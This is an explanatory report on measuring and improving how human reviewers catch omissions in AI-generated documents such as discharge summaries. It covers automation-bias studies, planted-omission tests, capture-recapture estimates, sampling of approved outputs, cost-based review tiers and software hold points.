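In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was lying and whether a factual claim was right. Some people worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked through smaller questions that Gemini had prepared, often with its answers already filled in. The most common answer from three people counted as the human judgement.

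| | Alone | With three possible answers | With smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | not compared |
| Correct where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | not compared | 21.8% |

People with AI help were right much less often on the questions that the AI got wrong, which are the ones where a human reviewer is most needed. They gained accuracy on the questions that the AI got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed and the first row alone doesn't show the harm.

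Shi and colleagues caution that these are not causal estimates. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The drop of about 16 percentage points is still large enough to take seriously, and it is consistent with the experiments in which people gave up correct judgements after seeing wrong advice.

Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem by itself. In the test about lying, the researchers hid which answer the AI preferred. When that answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list still picked the right one only 11% of the time.

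The study also gives a reason to keep people involved. On 12.7% of all questions, Sonnet was wrong and people working alone were right, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. People's errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. If omissions follow the same pattern, adding a person to an AI checker will catch more than adding an AI from another company, but only if the person works independently.

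In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs in code. Shi and colleagues report that it improved people's performance, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone. The experiment covered bugs in general, so it doesn't give a catch rate for omissions.

### When to show the flags, and in what form

The safest time to show AI flags is after the reviewer has recorded their own search. The ward doctor could trace the grade A facts into the summary, submit the results, and only then see what the checker flagged. Seeing the flags earlier may draw the doctor's attention to some places and away from others. No experiment has tested this order on omissions, and studies of other tasks have found mixed results when people judge first. But it takes little extra effort and preserves the chance that the doctor finds something the checker missed.

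Reviewers should not see a green tick or a message such as "No omissions found". In the worked example, about one in seven summaries with that message would have an omission. Leaving the message out isn't quite enough, because reviewers will soon learn that a summary without flags has passed. If they must see the flags before they finish reviewing, the screen could give the measured figure instead, such as "14 of every 100 summaries without a flag still lack something important".

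Each flag should name one missing fact and quote the passage in the source that contains it. A doctor can check "Allergic to penicillin (allergy entry): not found in the summary" in a few seconds, but a score like "Completeness: 9 out of 10" leaves them to reread the whole summary. So the pipeline may be worth its higher price for serious cases, even though the single prompt flags more notes. On the real scribe notes with a verified omission, about three-quarters of the notes the pipeline flagged had a flag that named the fact the earlier audit had found missing.

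Some evidence supports showing the source passage without the checker's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusion. An omission flag could likewise show the allergy entry with the question "Where is this in the summary?" The doctor would have to give a location or answer "absent". This would also make it harder to accept a false alarm without looking.

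The number of flags also matters. With ten OmitEHR candidates per summary, both clinicians rejected between four and five on average. If each flag takes 30 seconds to check, ten take five minutes, which may be reasonable for a hospital discharge summary but not for notes from a routine meeting. Reviewers could see the three most serious flags first and open the rest if any of those is correct.

Before anyone relies on the flags, the organisation should set the threshold using its own outputs, including some that people have carefully confirmed to be complete. As with a checklist, it needs to repeat this whenever either model changes.

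## Measuring how many omissions a review catches

An approval rate doesn't measure how many omissions reviewers miss. Suppose that hospital reviewers approve 950 of 1,000 AI summaries and send back the other 50 as incomplete. If only those 50 lacked something important, the reviewers caught every incomplete summary. If 250 did, they caught only one in five and approved the other 200. The approval rate is 95% in both cases. It may also depend on who wrote the text. *For the record* reports that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians had drafted with AI. Those notes may have been better, or people may be more willing to approve text they helped write.

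Edit counts are no more informative, because reviewers don't fix omissions they haven't noticed. Yet *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers often assess AI-drafted replies to patients by message length and edit distance, a measure of how much the final text differs from the draft. Reviewers' confidence doesn't help much either, since the programmers who worked with AI coding agents were confident about most of the defects they had failed to fix.

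To measure a catch rate, the hospital has to learn about omissions that its reviewers did not report. It can plant omissions and count how many the reviewers find, compare the findings of two independent reviewers, or recheck a sample of approved summaries.

### Planting omissions

A *planted omission* is one that someone puts into an output on purpose to test whether reviewers find it. The hospital could run a test in six steps:

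1. Choose 60 summaries and have someone trace each patient's important facts into the summary, adding any that are missing.
2. Pick 30 of the summaries at random and remove one item from each, noting its grade. Make a trivial edit to the other 30, so that signs of editing don't identify the incomplete ones.
3. Look for each removed item under other headings and in other words, and remove it there too.
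4. Ask someone who hasn't seen the originals to guess which summaries lack something, without access to the records. If the guesses are clearly better than chance, rewrite the sentences around the gaps.
5. Mix the 60 summaries and give them to reviewers in the usual format, with the usual time.
6. Count a catch only if the reviewer names the missing item. Count a false alarm whenever a reviewer flags a complete summary, unless the record shows that the flag is right.

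Step 3 matters because an item often appears in more than one place. If someone deletes the penicillin allergy from its own line, but the account of day two still says that doctors chose another antibiotic because of it, the allergy is misplaced rather than missing. Step 4 would reveal a sentence that still refers to the deleted line, such as "For the same reason, avoid amoxicillin".

If reviewers catch 9 of the 30 planted omissions, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 48%. If they also flag 3 of the 30 complete summaries, the false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval of 3% to 26%. With 100 planted omissions and the same catch rate, the catch-rate interval would shrink to 22% to 40%. These intervals assume that the reviews are independent, so they are too narrow if a few people did all the reviewing.

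The hospital should also report the catch rate for the gravest omissions separately. If only 10 of the 30 omissions were grade A and reviewers caught 2 of those, the interval for grade A would run from 6% to 51%, which is too wide to be very useful. So it makes sense to plant more grade A omissions than would occur naturally, and to calculate the catch rate for each grade.

A stronger design uses two versions of every summary, one complete and one with an omission, and shows each reviewer only one of them. Without this pairing, the incomplete summaries might happen to be longer or harder than the complete ones. Fox and colleagues paired their test notes this way for AI checkers. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, used pairing with people, showing 83 airport security officers 600 X-ray images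 with or without a threat.

#### Choosing what to remove

Software engineers have planted defects for decades, and critics have long objected that planted defects are too easy to find. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, attribute this objection to Musa, who argued that naturally occurring defects are difficult to imitate. Planted omissions could also be too easy to find, because someone asked to remove "something important" will probably think of allergies first, and so will the reviewers.

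The hospital can reduce this problem by copying real omissions from its log. It should include some that the reviewers' checklist covers and some that it doesn't, because a test made up only of checklist items would measure how well reviewers use the checklist but not how much the checklist leaves out. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test with a similar mix, in which half of the prohibited items came from the airport's training system and half were new.

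#### Keeping planted omissions out of patients' care

Planting omissions in old cases on a separate system is safest, because nobody will treat a patient using those summaries. But reviewers will know they are being tested and may search harder than usual. Planting omissions in the normal queue gives a more realistic result, though a family doctor could receive a deliberately incomplete summary.

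Airports have a useful safeguard against a similar risk. When a security officer reports a planted threat, the system immediately identifies it as planted, and the officer must inspect the same bag again without it. A hospital would need to go further and do this for missed omissions too:

- The software keeps the complete summary and can never send the test copy to anyone outside the review.
- When the reviewer submits a decision, right or wrong, the screen shows what was missing and opens the complete summary for a proper review.
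- Somebody compares the list of planted omissions with the list of released summaries every day.
- Urgent summaries never enter the test.

The second review is necessary because the original may have problems of its own, and the reviewer made corrections only in the test copy. If 3% of summaries are test copies, this adds about 3% to the reviewers' work. The hospital should tell reviewers beforehand that it plants omissions, but not when.

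### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have the longest experience with this kind of test. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the introduction in the United States of *threat image projection*, which aviation officials hoped would make security officers more diligent. The system inserts stored images of guns, bombs and other prohibited items into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices them. It typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags.

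In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether airport security officers' scores on planted threats predict how well they catch real prohibited items. They analysed about 1.2 million planted threats at one European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real items past security. Officers with higher scores were also better at catching the smuggled items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 48% higher odds of catching an item, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 85%, compared with the average of 79%.

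But it took about 100 planted threats per officer to separate better from worse performers with a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough only for a first indication. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. A hospital reviewer who handles 20 summaries a week, 3% of them with a planted omission, would need more than three years to see 100 planted omissions. The hospital should therefore use the results to judge its review process, not to rank reviewers.

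#### Whether the tests keep people alert

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and real bombs in luggage are extremely rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets reduce these misses. In four experiments, students searched screens of letters for rare targets, such as a T among Ls. The researchers measured performance only on the ordinary screens, not on those they had added to plant targets.

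Planted targets improved detection in all four experiments without noticeably increasing false alarms. In the last experiment, students found 74.4% of the real targets in sessions with planted targets and 68.7% in sessions without them. Planted targets helped even when no feedback followed them, but students who received feedback did better overall.

The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were of one kind, they became no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking suggested that the students looked first at letters resembling the targets they had seen most often. A hospital that plants only allergy omissions may therefore get reviewers who notice missing allergies but overlook the omission of pending test results.

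Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. But planted threats don't prevent fatigue. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, mentions a study of planted-threat data in which officers' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

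In all of this research, people had to find something visible, whereas a reviewer looking for omissions has to notice that something is missing. Planted omissions would probably refresh reviewers' attention, perhaps briefly, as a visible failure seemed to do for the programmers, but nobody appears to have tested this with documents. Measuring the catch rate is therefore the better reason to plant them.

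Unrealistic tests are another concern because people may learn to recognise the test instead of the problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers judged that 34% of planted images looked wrong or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The effect on scores was small, though. In their 2025 paper, Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that removing one common fault, threats at an odd angle to everything around them, would raise the share of missed threats from 11.7% to 12.8%.

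### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate how many omissions a review missed, without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many already have marks. In a document review, two reviewers' findings take the place of the two catches.

Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 real omissions in a long report, another independently finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer found half of all the omissions. Since that reviewer found 10, there should be about 20 in total. If the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ omissions and share *m*, the formula is

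*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 16 different omissions (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about 4 unfound. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, a catch rate of 60%, and the second found 6 of the first's 12, a catch rate of 50%.

With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples, gives (13 × 11 / 7) − 1, or about 19.4, with a rough 95% interval that extends to about 25. Since the reviewers have already found 16 omissions, they could have missed anywhere from zero to nine.

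A single decision about whether two findings are the same also makes a large difference:

| Omissions on both lists | Estimated total | Found by at least one reviewer | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 7 | 17 | 15 | 2 |

If one reviewer writes "kidney test missing" and the other "no follow-up for kidneys", someone has to decide whether they mean the same omission. That is easier if both reviewers note where the missing fact is in the source. Someone should also remove false alarms before counting, because a false alarm on only one list raises the estimate.

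#### Omissions that are hard for both reviewers

The formula assumes that when one reviewer finds an omission, the other is no more likely to have found it too. But some omissions are obvious and others are very hard to notice. Suppose the report has the same 20 omissions as before, plus 10 that depend on a footnote neither reviewer reads. The two lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30, with 14 unfound instead of 4.

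The estimate will also be too low if the reviewers talk to each other or use the same incomplete checklist. If they specialise, it will probably be too high. A pharmacist who checks drugs and a nurse who checks pending tests may have almost no findings in common, and the formula gives a high estimate of remaining omissions when findings rarely overlap. Giving reviewers different starting points therefore helps them catch more omissions but makes it harder to estimate how many are left.

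#### How the method performed in software inspections

Software engineers have tested the method on documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) used data from 25 professionals at NASA who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 defects each. Omissions were one of the defect types, but the analysis didn't separate them from the others.

With two inspectors, the simple formula above gave a median estimate 45% below the true number. Two other versions were 36% and 52% too low. One version came closer on average but sometimes gave estimates that were far too high, in one case about four times the true number. Multiplying the low estimates by a fixed correction did not work because the error varied too much between documents. The researchers advise against using the method with fewer than four inspectors unless an organisation has shown that it works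 there. With four or more, the best versions had median errors of 5% to 16%.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more optimistic. They simulated 48,000 inspections of documents with 30 defects and tested whether the estimated number of defects led to the right decision about inspecting again. Chapman's version of the estimate did best, and was better than never inspecting again. An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. For example, if inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects and the organisation requires them to find 57%, an estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but the inspection passes whether the total is taken as 24 or 30.

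Results on natural defects are less consistent. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used requirements documents from a student project and found that estimates tended to be too low after one inspection and too high after two. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, concluded that the field needed more experience from actual use.

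Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied the method to AI agent actions missing from every activity log. On a test system that actually lost records, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 others. This accuracy required a record of the system's final state as well as the logs. With the logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

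The simulated tests in the same paper are a better warning for reviewers. Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the final-state record couldn't show. Similarly, an omission can be hard for two reviewers to spot for the same reason. When that loss was a fifth higher, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The intervals were hardly any wider, so someone looking only at the estimate would have had no reason to doubt it.

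Therefore, if a hospital's two reviewers did not specialise and the estimate suggests that they missed many omissions, another review is probably worthwhile. However, an estimate near zero is a poor reason to stop reviewing.

### Sampling what reviewers approved

The third measurement comes from legal disputes, in which lawyers may have to search millions of documents for the relevant ones. After the search, they can check a random sample of the documents they haven't reviewed. The share of relevant documents in that sample is an estimate of *elusion*, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population.

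A hospital can also pick approved summaries at random and ask someone who didn't review them to trace the important facts from each record into the summary. If this check finds no omissions in 150 approved summaries, the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of all approved summaries have one. When the count is zero, dividing 3 by the sample size gives this approximate upper limit, and 3 / 150 is 2%.

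This limit holds only if the second check finds every incomplete summary in the sample. If it finds half of them, the true limit is twice as high, at about 4%. The general correction is to divide by the second check's catch rate:

| Share of incomplete summaries that the second check finds | Upper limit if it finds none in 150 | Sample needed for a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 150 |
| 75% | 2.6% | 200 |
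| 50% | 4.0% | 300 |
| 30% | 6.6% | 500 |

The same correction applies when the check finds omissions. If it finds them in 6 of 150 summaries (4%) and its catch rate is 50%, the best estimate is that about 8% of approved summaries are incomplete.

To estimate the second check's catch rate, the hospital can plant omissions in copies of some of the sampled summaries. This estimate is also uncertain. If the checker finds 15 of 30 planted omissions, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and at 33% the upper limit becomes 6%. Alternatively, two people could check the sample independently, and the hospital could estimate each person's catch rate from the overlap in what they find. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes this method, called capture-recapture, for factory inspections. It would still overestimate the catch rates if some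 omissions are hard for both people to find.

#### From a sample to a catch rate

The share of approved summaries with an omission can be low because reviewers catch most omissions or because the AI rarely leaves anything out. To work out a catch rate, a hospital also needs to count the incomplete summaries that reviewers sent back.

Suppose reviewers correctly send back 60 of 1,000 summaries as incomplete and approve the other 940. A perfect second check of 150 approved summaries finds omissions in 6, or 4%, which suggests that about 38 of the 940 are incomplete. The reviewers therefore caught 60 of about 98 incomplete summaries, or 61%. But the 95% interval for the 4% runs from about 2% to 8%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 43% to 78%.

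An error of a few percentage points in the sample therefore becomes an uncertainty of 35 points in the catch rate. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) describes the same problem in legal review, arguing that vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can measure the share of relevant documents found. Lawyers have used a standard sample of 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of at most 2 percentage points. If about 2% of approved summaries have an omission, a sample of that size reduces the margin to about 0.6 points, but rechecking 2,399 summaries at 20 minutes each would take about 800 hours.

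Unlike planting, sampling measures omissions that the AI really made, and it can reveal kinds that nobody thought to plant. The two methods work best together, because planted omissions show how far to trust the second check.

### A fair test of a verification condition

If a hospital requires reviewers to trace every grade A fact before they approve a summary, a fair trial of the rule would compare it with ordinary review over the same period. Comparing catch rates before and after the rule isn't enough, since the AI, the staff or the patients may have changed too.

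For example, the hospital could randomly assign 36 reviewers to two groups of 18. Both groups get the same 20 summaries and records, and 20 minutes for each summary. One group reviews as it normally does. The other must list the grade A facts before opening the summary, then record where each one appears. Ten of the summaries have a planted omission, five grade A and five grade B, and the other ten are complete. The work takes each reviewer just under seven hours, spread over several days.

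Both groups need equal time because people may find more omissions by spending longer on a summary. If the second group had 40 minutes and the first had 10, nobody could tell whether the list or the extra half hour caused any difference in the results. Whoever chooses the planted omissions should not know what the required check covers, and whoever scores the answers should not know which group they came from.

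The size of the trial depends on the difference it needs to detect. Suppose that ordinary review catches 30% of planted omissions and the required check catches 50%. If all the results were independent, 93 planted omissions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But some reviewers are better than others, so results from the same reviewer are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1 and each reviewer gets ten planted omissions, each group needs about 177, so it has 18 reviewers.

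The trial must also count false alarms, in case the required check simply makes reviewers readier to flag things.

A one-week test also can't show whether reviewers will still do the check properly once it becomes routine. Both groups should continue for several months in normal work, with planted omissions in about 3% of summaries and the safeguards described above. If each reviewer handles 20 summaries a week, each group will get about 11 planted omissions a week and take about four months to collect as many as in the first test. The hospital should also look up some of the recorded locations to see whether reviewers are still searching for the facts or only filling in the form.

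No existing study has all of these features. The peer review study by Chauvin and colleagues comes closest in what it measured, counting both omissions caught and false alarms, but its two groups had different tasks. Speich and colleagues randomly assigned a reminder in their trials but didn't measure what reviewers noticed.

Among studies of AI output, the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues had a control group and included both flawed and sound plans, but it planted only one omission. The simulation by Biro and colleagues used realistic messages to patients, and the paediatric discharge trial took place in real care, but neither compared different ways of reviewing AI drafts. None of these studies measured whether reviewers caught more omissions after using a required check for several weeks.

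## Deciding which outputs get the full check, and holding approval until it is done

An organisation that knows how many omissions its reviewers miss still has to decide which outputs deserve a better check. A full check is worth doing if it avoids more harm, on average, than it costs:

chance of an omission × added catch rate × harm > cost of the check.

The chance of an omission is the share of outputs of this kind that lack something important. The added catch rate is the share of those incomplete outputs that the full check would catch, minus the share that ordinary review catches. The harm is the average damage caused by an omission that gets through.

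Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs have an omission. Ordinary review catches 3 of the 10 and the full check would catch 7, so the added catch rate is 40 percentage points. If each omission that gets through does $5,000 of harm on average, the full check prevents 0.10 × 0.40 × $5,000, or $200, of harm per output. At $90 an hour, the 20 extra minutes of a reviewer's time cost $30, far less than the harm prevented.

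### When the full check isn't worth it

Any one of these inputs can fall a long way before the check is no longer worth its cost. If the other two stay constant, the check still breaks even when the chance of an omission falls to 1.5%, the added catch rate to 6 points, or the harm to $750. Much smaller drops are enough if all three fall together. With a 5% chance of an omission, 20 added points and $2,000 of harm, the check is worth only $20 and still costs $30.

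Harm is usually the hardest input to estimate. A manager can avoid putting a figure on it by calculating the cost of stopping one omission. In the first example, checking 100 outputs costs $3,000 and stops four omissions, or $750 each. The manager can probably judge whether preventing a missing allergy is worth $750, even without knowing how much one would cost.

The average harm per omission can also mislead when most omissions are harmless. Suppose 19 in 20 omissions do no harm and the twentieth does $100,000 of harm, so the average is still $5,000. If the full check raises the catch rate by 40 percentage points for harmless omissions but only 5 for dangerous ones, it is worth 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $25, which is less than it costs. The comparison therefore needs the catch rate for dangerous omissions, even though that is harder to measure.

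The estimate of harm should include harm to people outside the organisation. If a hospital counts only the complaints and legal claims it receives, it will check too little, because most of the harm from a bad summary falls on the patient and the family doctor. *AI Debt*, a 2026 preprint about the hidden burdens created by unvalidated AI work, similarly points out that the people who create these burdens are often not the ones who bear them.

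### Choosing how deep to go

The choice is rarely between a full check and none. In the hospital example, listing and tracing all 40 facts took 32 minutes on top of the final reading, and doing so for only the 12 gravest took 10 minutes. At $90 an hour, that is $48 for the full list and $15 for the short one. The table assumes that the short list adds 25 points to the catch rate and the full list adds 40:

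| Output | Chance of an omission | Harm | Short list is worth | Full list is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge summary | 15% | $10,000 | $375 | $600 |
| Summary of a supplier contract | 10% | $1,000 | $25 | $40 |
| Notes of an internal meeting | 20% | $50 | $2.50 | $4 |

The discharge summary is worth checking against the full list, because going beyond the short list avoids another $225 of harm for another $33. The contract summary is worth checking against only the short list. Neither check is worth doing for the meeting notes, although they are the most likely to have an omission.

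The answer changes when reviewers run out of time. Suppose a hospital produces 100 discharge summaries a week and has 20 hours to check them. It could trace the full list for 37 summaries and avoid $22,200 of harm. If it traced the short list for all 100, it would avoid $37,500 and have over three hours left, enough to extend the check to the full list for the nine riskiest patients. A hospital that is short of time should therefore start with a brief check of every summary. On these figures it should also ask for more staff, since the 33 extra hours needed to trace the full list for every summary would cost about $3,000 and avoid roughly another $20,000 of harm.

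An AI checker's flags can be a reason to check an output more deeply, but a clean result isn't enough reason to skip that check. With the best single prompt in the tests of AI checkers, a clean result would lower the chance of an omission only from 10% to about 7%, so the full check in the first example would still be worth about $140.

### Three tiers

Nobody will do this calculation for every document. An organisation can do it once for each kind of output and then sort them into tiers:

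| Tier | Example outputs | What must happen before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Notes of an internal meeting, a first draft of a routine email | The person who will use the output reads it and asks what is missing |
| Standard | Summary of a supplier contract, note of a routine consultation | The reviewer completes a short standing checklist and records where each item is in the source and the output |
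| Full | Hospital discharge summary, memo recommending a new payroll system | The reviewer makes an expectation list before opening the output and traces every item. A second person independently lists the gravest items. For a plan, the people who would deal with a failure also submit written objections |

An output's use should determine its tier, and someone should assign the tier before anyone reads the text, since a summary may be short only because the AI left things out. If the use changes, the tier should too. For example, meeting notes belong in the light tier until a manager wants to rely on them in a disciplinary hearing.

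Reviewers should run the full check on a small random sample of outputs from the light and standard tiers. If omissions in one kind of output turn out to be more common or more harmful than expected, that kind can move to a higher tier. Some outputs should also move down, because reviewers will eventually get careless if the full tier keeps growing.

### The burden of checking

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Feigh (2026), a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, says that checking AI output takes mental effort and motivation as well as time. A paper for a 2026 information systems conference calls this the verification burden.

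Reviewing takes mental effort partly because reviewers don't know when to stop. Writers usually know when they have finished, but a reviewer doesn't know whether the output has an error, where it might be or what it would look like. An expectation list is still hard work to make, but it should help because the reviewer has finished tracing once every item has an answer.

Finding a mistake adds time because it leads to a correction and another check. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work. A doctor who notices that a summary is missing a blood culture should therefore be able to type it in rather than regenerate the whole summary and start over.

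Reviewers lose motivation because checks often find nothing. If 10% of outputs have an omission, at least nine in ten full checks will find no real omission, and the reviewer may conclude that the checks are a waste of time.

People may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Feigh mentions a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. The AI tools in that trial are now old, and the trial timed whole programming tasks rather than reviews. The result is still a good reason to time a few reviews instead of asking reviewers how long they take.

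A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) proposes measuring the time saved on drafting minus the time spent making sure the draft is trustworthy. If an AI system saves a doctor 25 minutes of writing and the full list takes 32 minutes to make and trace, the hospital loses 7 minutes on each summary and might do better to have the doctor write it. But doctors leave things out too, so the comparison should include the omissions in both versions, and the doctor's version may also need a check.

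When one person saves time by using AI, someone else often has to do the checking. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes a study of poor AI-generated work that people passed on without checking. About 40% of it went between colleagues of the same rank, and 18% went from staff to their managers. A team that counts only the hours its own members save will miss the hours that other people lose.

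#### More outputs than reviewers can handle

Rising volume can weaken a review even if the rules stay the same. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, their junior replacements may trust AI more and approve its work quickly. The added catch rate would fall, and a check worth $200 when experts did it might be worth much less. The organisation should measure its catch rate again after losing experienced reviewers.

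The shortage may be hard to avoid. *When we cannot keep up with verification*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises an economic model by Catalini, Hui and Wu in which AI produces work faster than people can check it, so checking becomes the bottleneck. This is a theoretical result, not a measurement of any workplace.

There is little direct evidence on how time pressure affects the search for omissions. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes a planned experiment that will use software logs to record how people verify AI-written literature reviews under different amounts of time pressure. The experiment has no results yet, and it may not reveal much about omissions because the errors the paper describes are invented citations and misleading conclusions.

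### How a hold point works

A busy reviewer can easily skip a check that exists only as a written policy. A *hold point* is a stage at which work cannot proceed until someone records a named check. In software for discharge summaries, it could work like this:

1. The summary stays closed until the reviewer submits an expectation list.
2. The "Approve" button stays locked until every item has an answer and a location in the record, plus a location in the summary if it appears there.
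3. If an item is absent or partly present, the button stays locked until someone adds the missing information or gives a written reason for leaving it out.
4. Approval applies to one version of the text. If anyone changes it, the software locks it again and shows the reviewer the change.
5. The "Reject" button is never locked, and the reviewer only has to name one thing that is missing.

Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a case in which the fourth rule would have helped. A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-written draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. The invented authorities were commission errors, but a hospital could make the same mistake with an omission if a doctor added the missing penicillin allergy and the system then sent the earlier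 version to the family doctor.

Another example from Hopkins supports recording a location in the source. In a different court case, lawyers obtained an independent transcript of a hearing and found 39 discrepancies between it and the AI-generated transcript the other side had filed. Nobody had found them by reading the filed transcript more carefully. Hopkins doesn't say how many of the 39 were omissions.

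The lock is of little use if reviewers feel they can't reject a summary. Feigh cites David Woods, who described in 1985 how automation can take over practical authority while a person remains responsible for the result. A reviewer with a target of 30 approvals a day is in much the same position. Time spent on a rejected summary should count as completed work, and the reviewer shouldn't have to defend the rejection to whoever is waiting for the document. But the hospital shouldn't reward rejections, because that would encourage false alarms.

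### Lessons from hard stops in prescribing software

Hospitals already use software that blocks some actions. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, distinguishes soft stops from hard stops. A *soft stop* usually lets the user continue after acknowledging a warning. A *hard stop* blocks a dangerous order, or allows it only after the user does something substantial, such as consulting a pharmacist. A hold point is a hard stop that blocks approval of an output until the full check is done.

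The best-known trial of hard stops shows that they can be both effective and dangerous. From 2006 to 2007, researchers led by Strom tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the clinicians placed 8,826 orders for either drug, and 342 set off an alert. Clinicians who got the nearly hard stop dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% for the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none of them came to harm.

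PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, treats the trial as an example of a warning that worked but had to be withdrawn. The trial measured prescribing, so it doesn't show that a hold point helps reviewers find omissions. Clinicians still reordered the drug within ten minutes after more than four in ten of the nearly hard-stop alerts.

The cost comparison should also include delay. Suppose that holding a summary has a 2% chance of causing a delay that does $2,000 of harm. That adds an expected $40 to the $30 of reviewer time, and the $70 total is still less than the $200 the check is worth. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm from delay rises to $200, and the $230 total is more than the check is worth.

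A hold point needs an override for urgent cases. If a patient is about to go home and nobody is free to finish the check, the doctor could release the discharge summary with a notice at the top listing the unchecked items. The software would record who released it and assign a named person to complete the check by the next morning. If staff release one summary in five this way, the hospital has probably required the full check for too many outputs or assigned too few people to review them.

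#### Alert fatigue and workarounds

People stop paying attention to warnings that are usually wrong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were not clinically relevant, so some overrides were probably sensible. But a clinician who has dismissed 20 pointless alerts may also dismiss an important one.

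Hold points could cause similar fatigue, since they stop complete outputs along with incomplete ones. TechTarget reports on a review of hard stops that included a study in which clinicians accepted them well, probably because they were infrequent. The reviewers also warned that unintended consequences are more likely when hard stops are not tested with users. Both points favour giving the full check to few outputs and trying it in one ward before the whole hospital adopts it.

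Even when approval is locked until the check is complete, reviewers can fill in the boxes without looking, just as they can with a checklist. A reviewer in a hurry might paste in yesterday's expectation list or enter "see record" for every location. None of these studies measured how often people do this in a check for omissions, but a hospital can look for signs of it. For example, a reviewer who completes 40 items in one minute, when the work should take about ten minutes, has almost certainly not looked.

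The software can make it easier to do the check honestly by letting reviewers highlight a passage in the record instead of typing its location. When reviewers repeatedly work around an item, the hospital should ask them why before it makes the approval rules stricter. The item may be badly worded, or the record may open too slowly for anyone to do the check in the time allowed.

### What the rules require

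The EU AI Act and the main NHS guidance on AI-written notes call for human oversight or review, but neither requires a separate check for omissions.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it won't apply to most AI summaries and memos. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, "remain aware" of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. The article doesn't mention omissions, although its reference to detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" could arguably include them.

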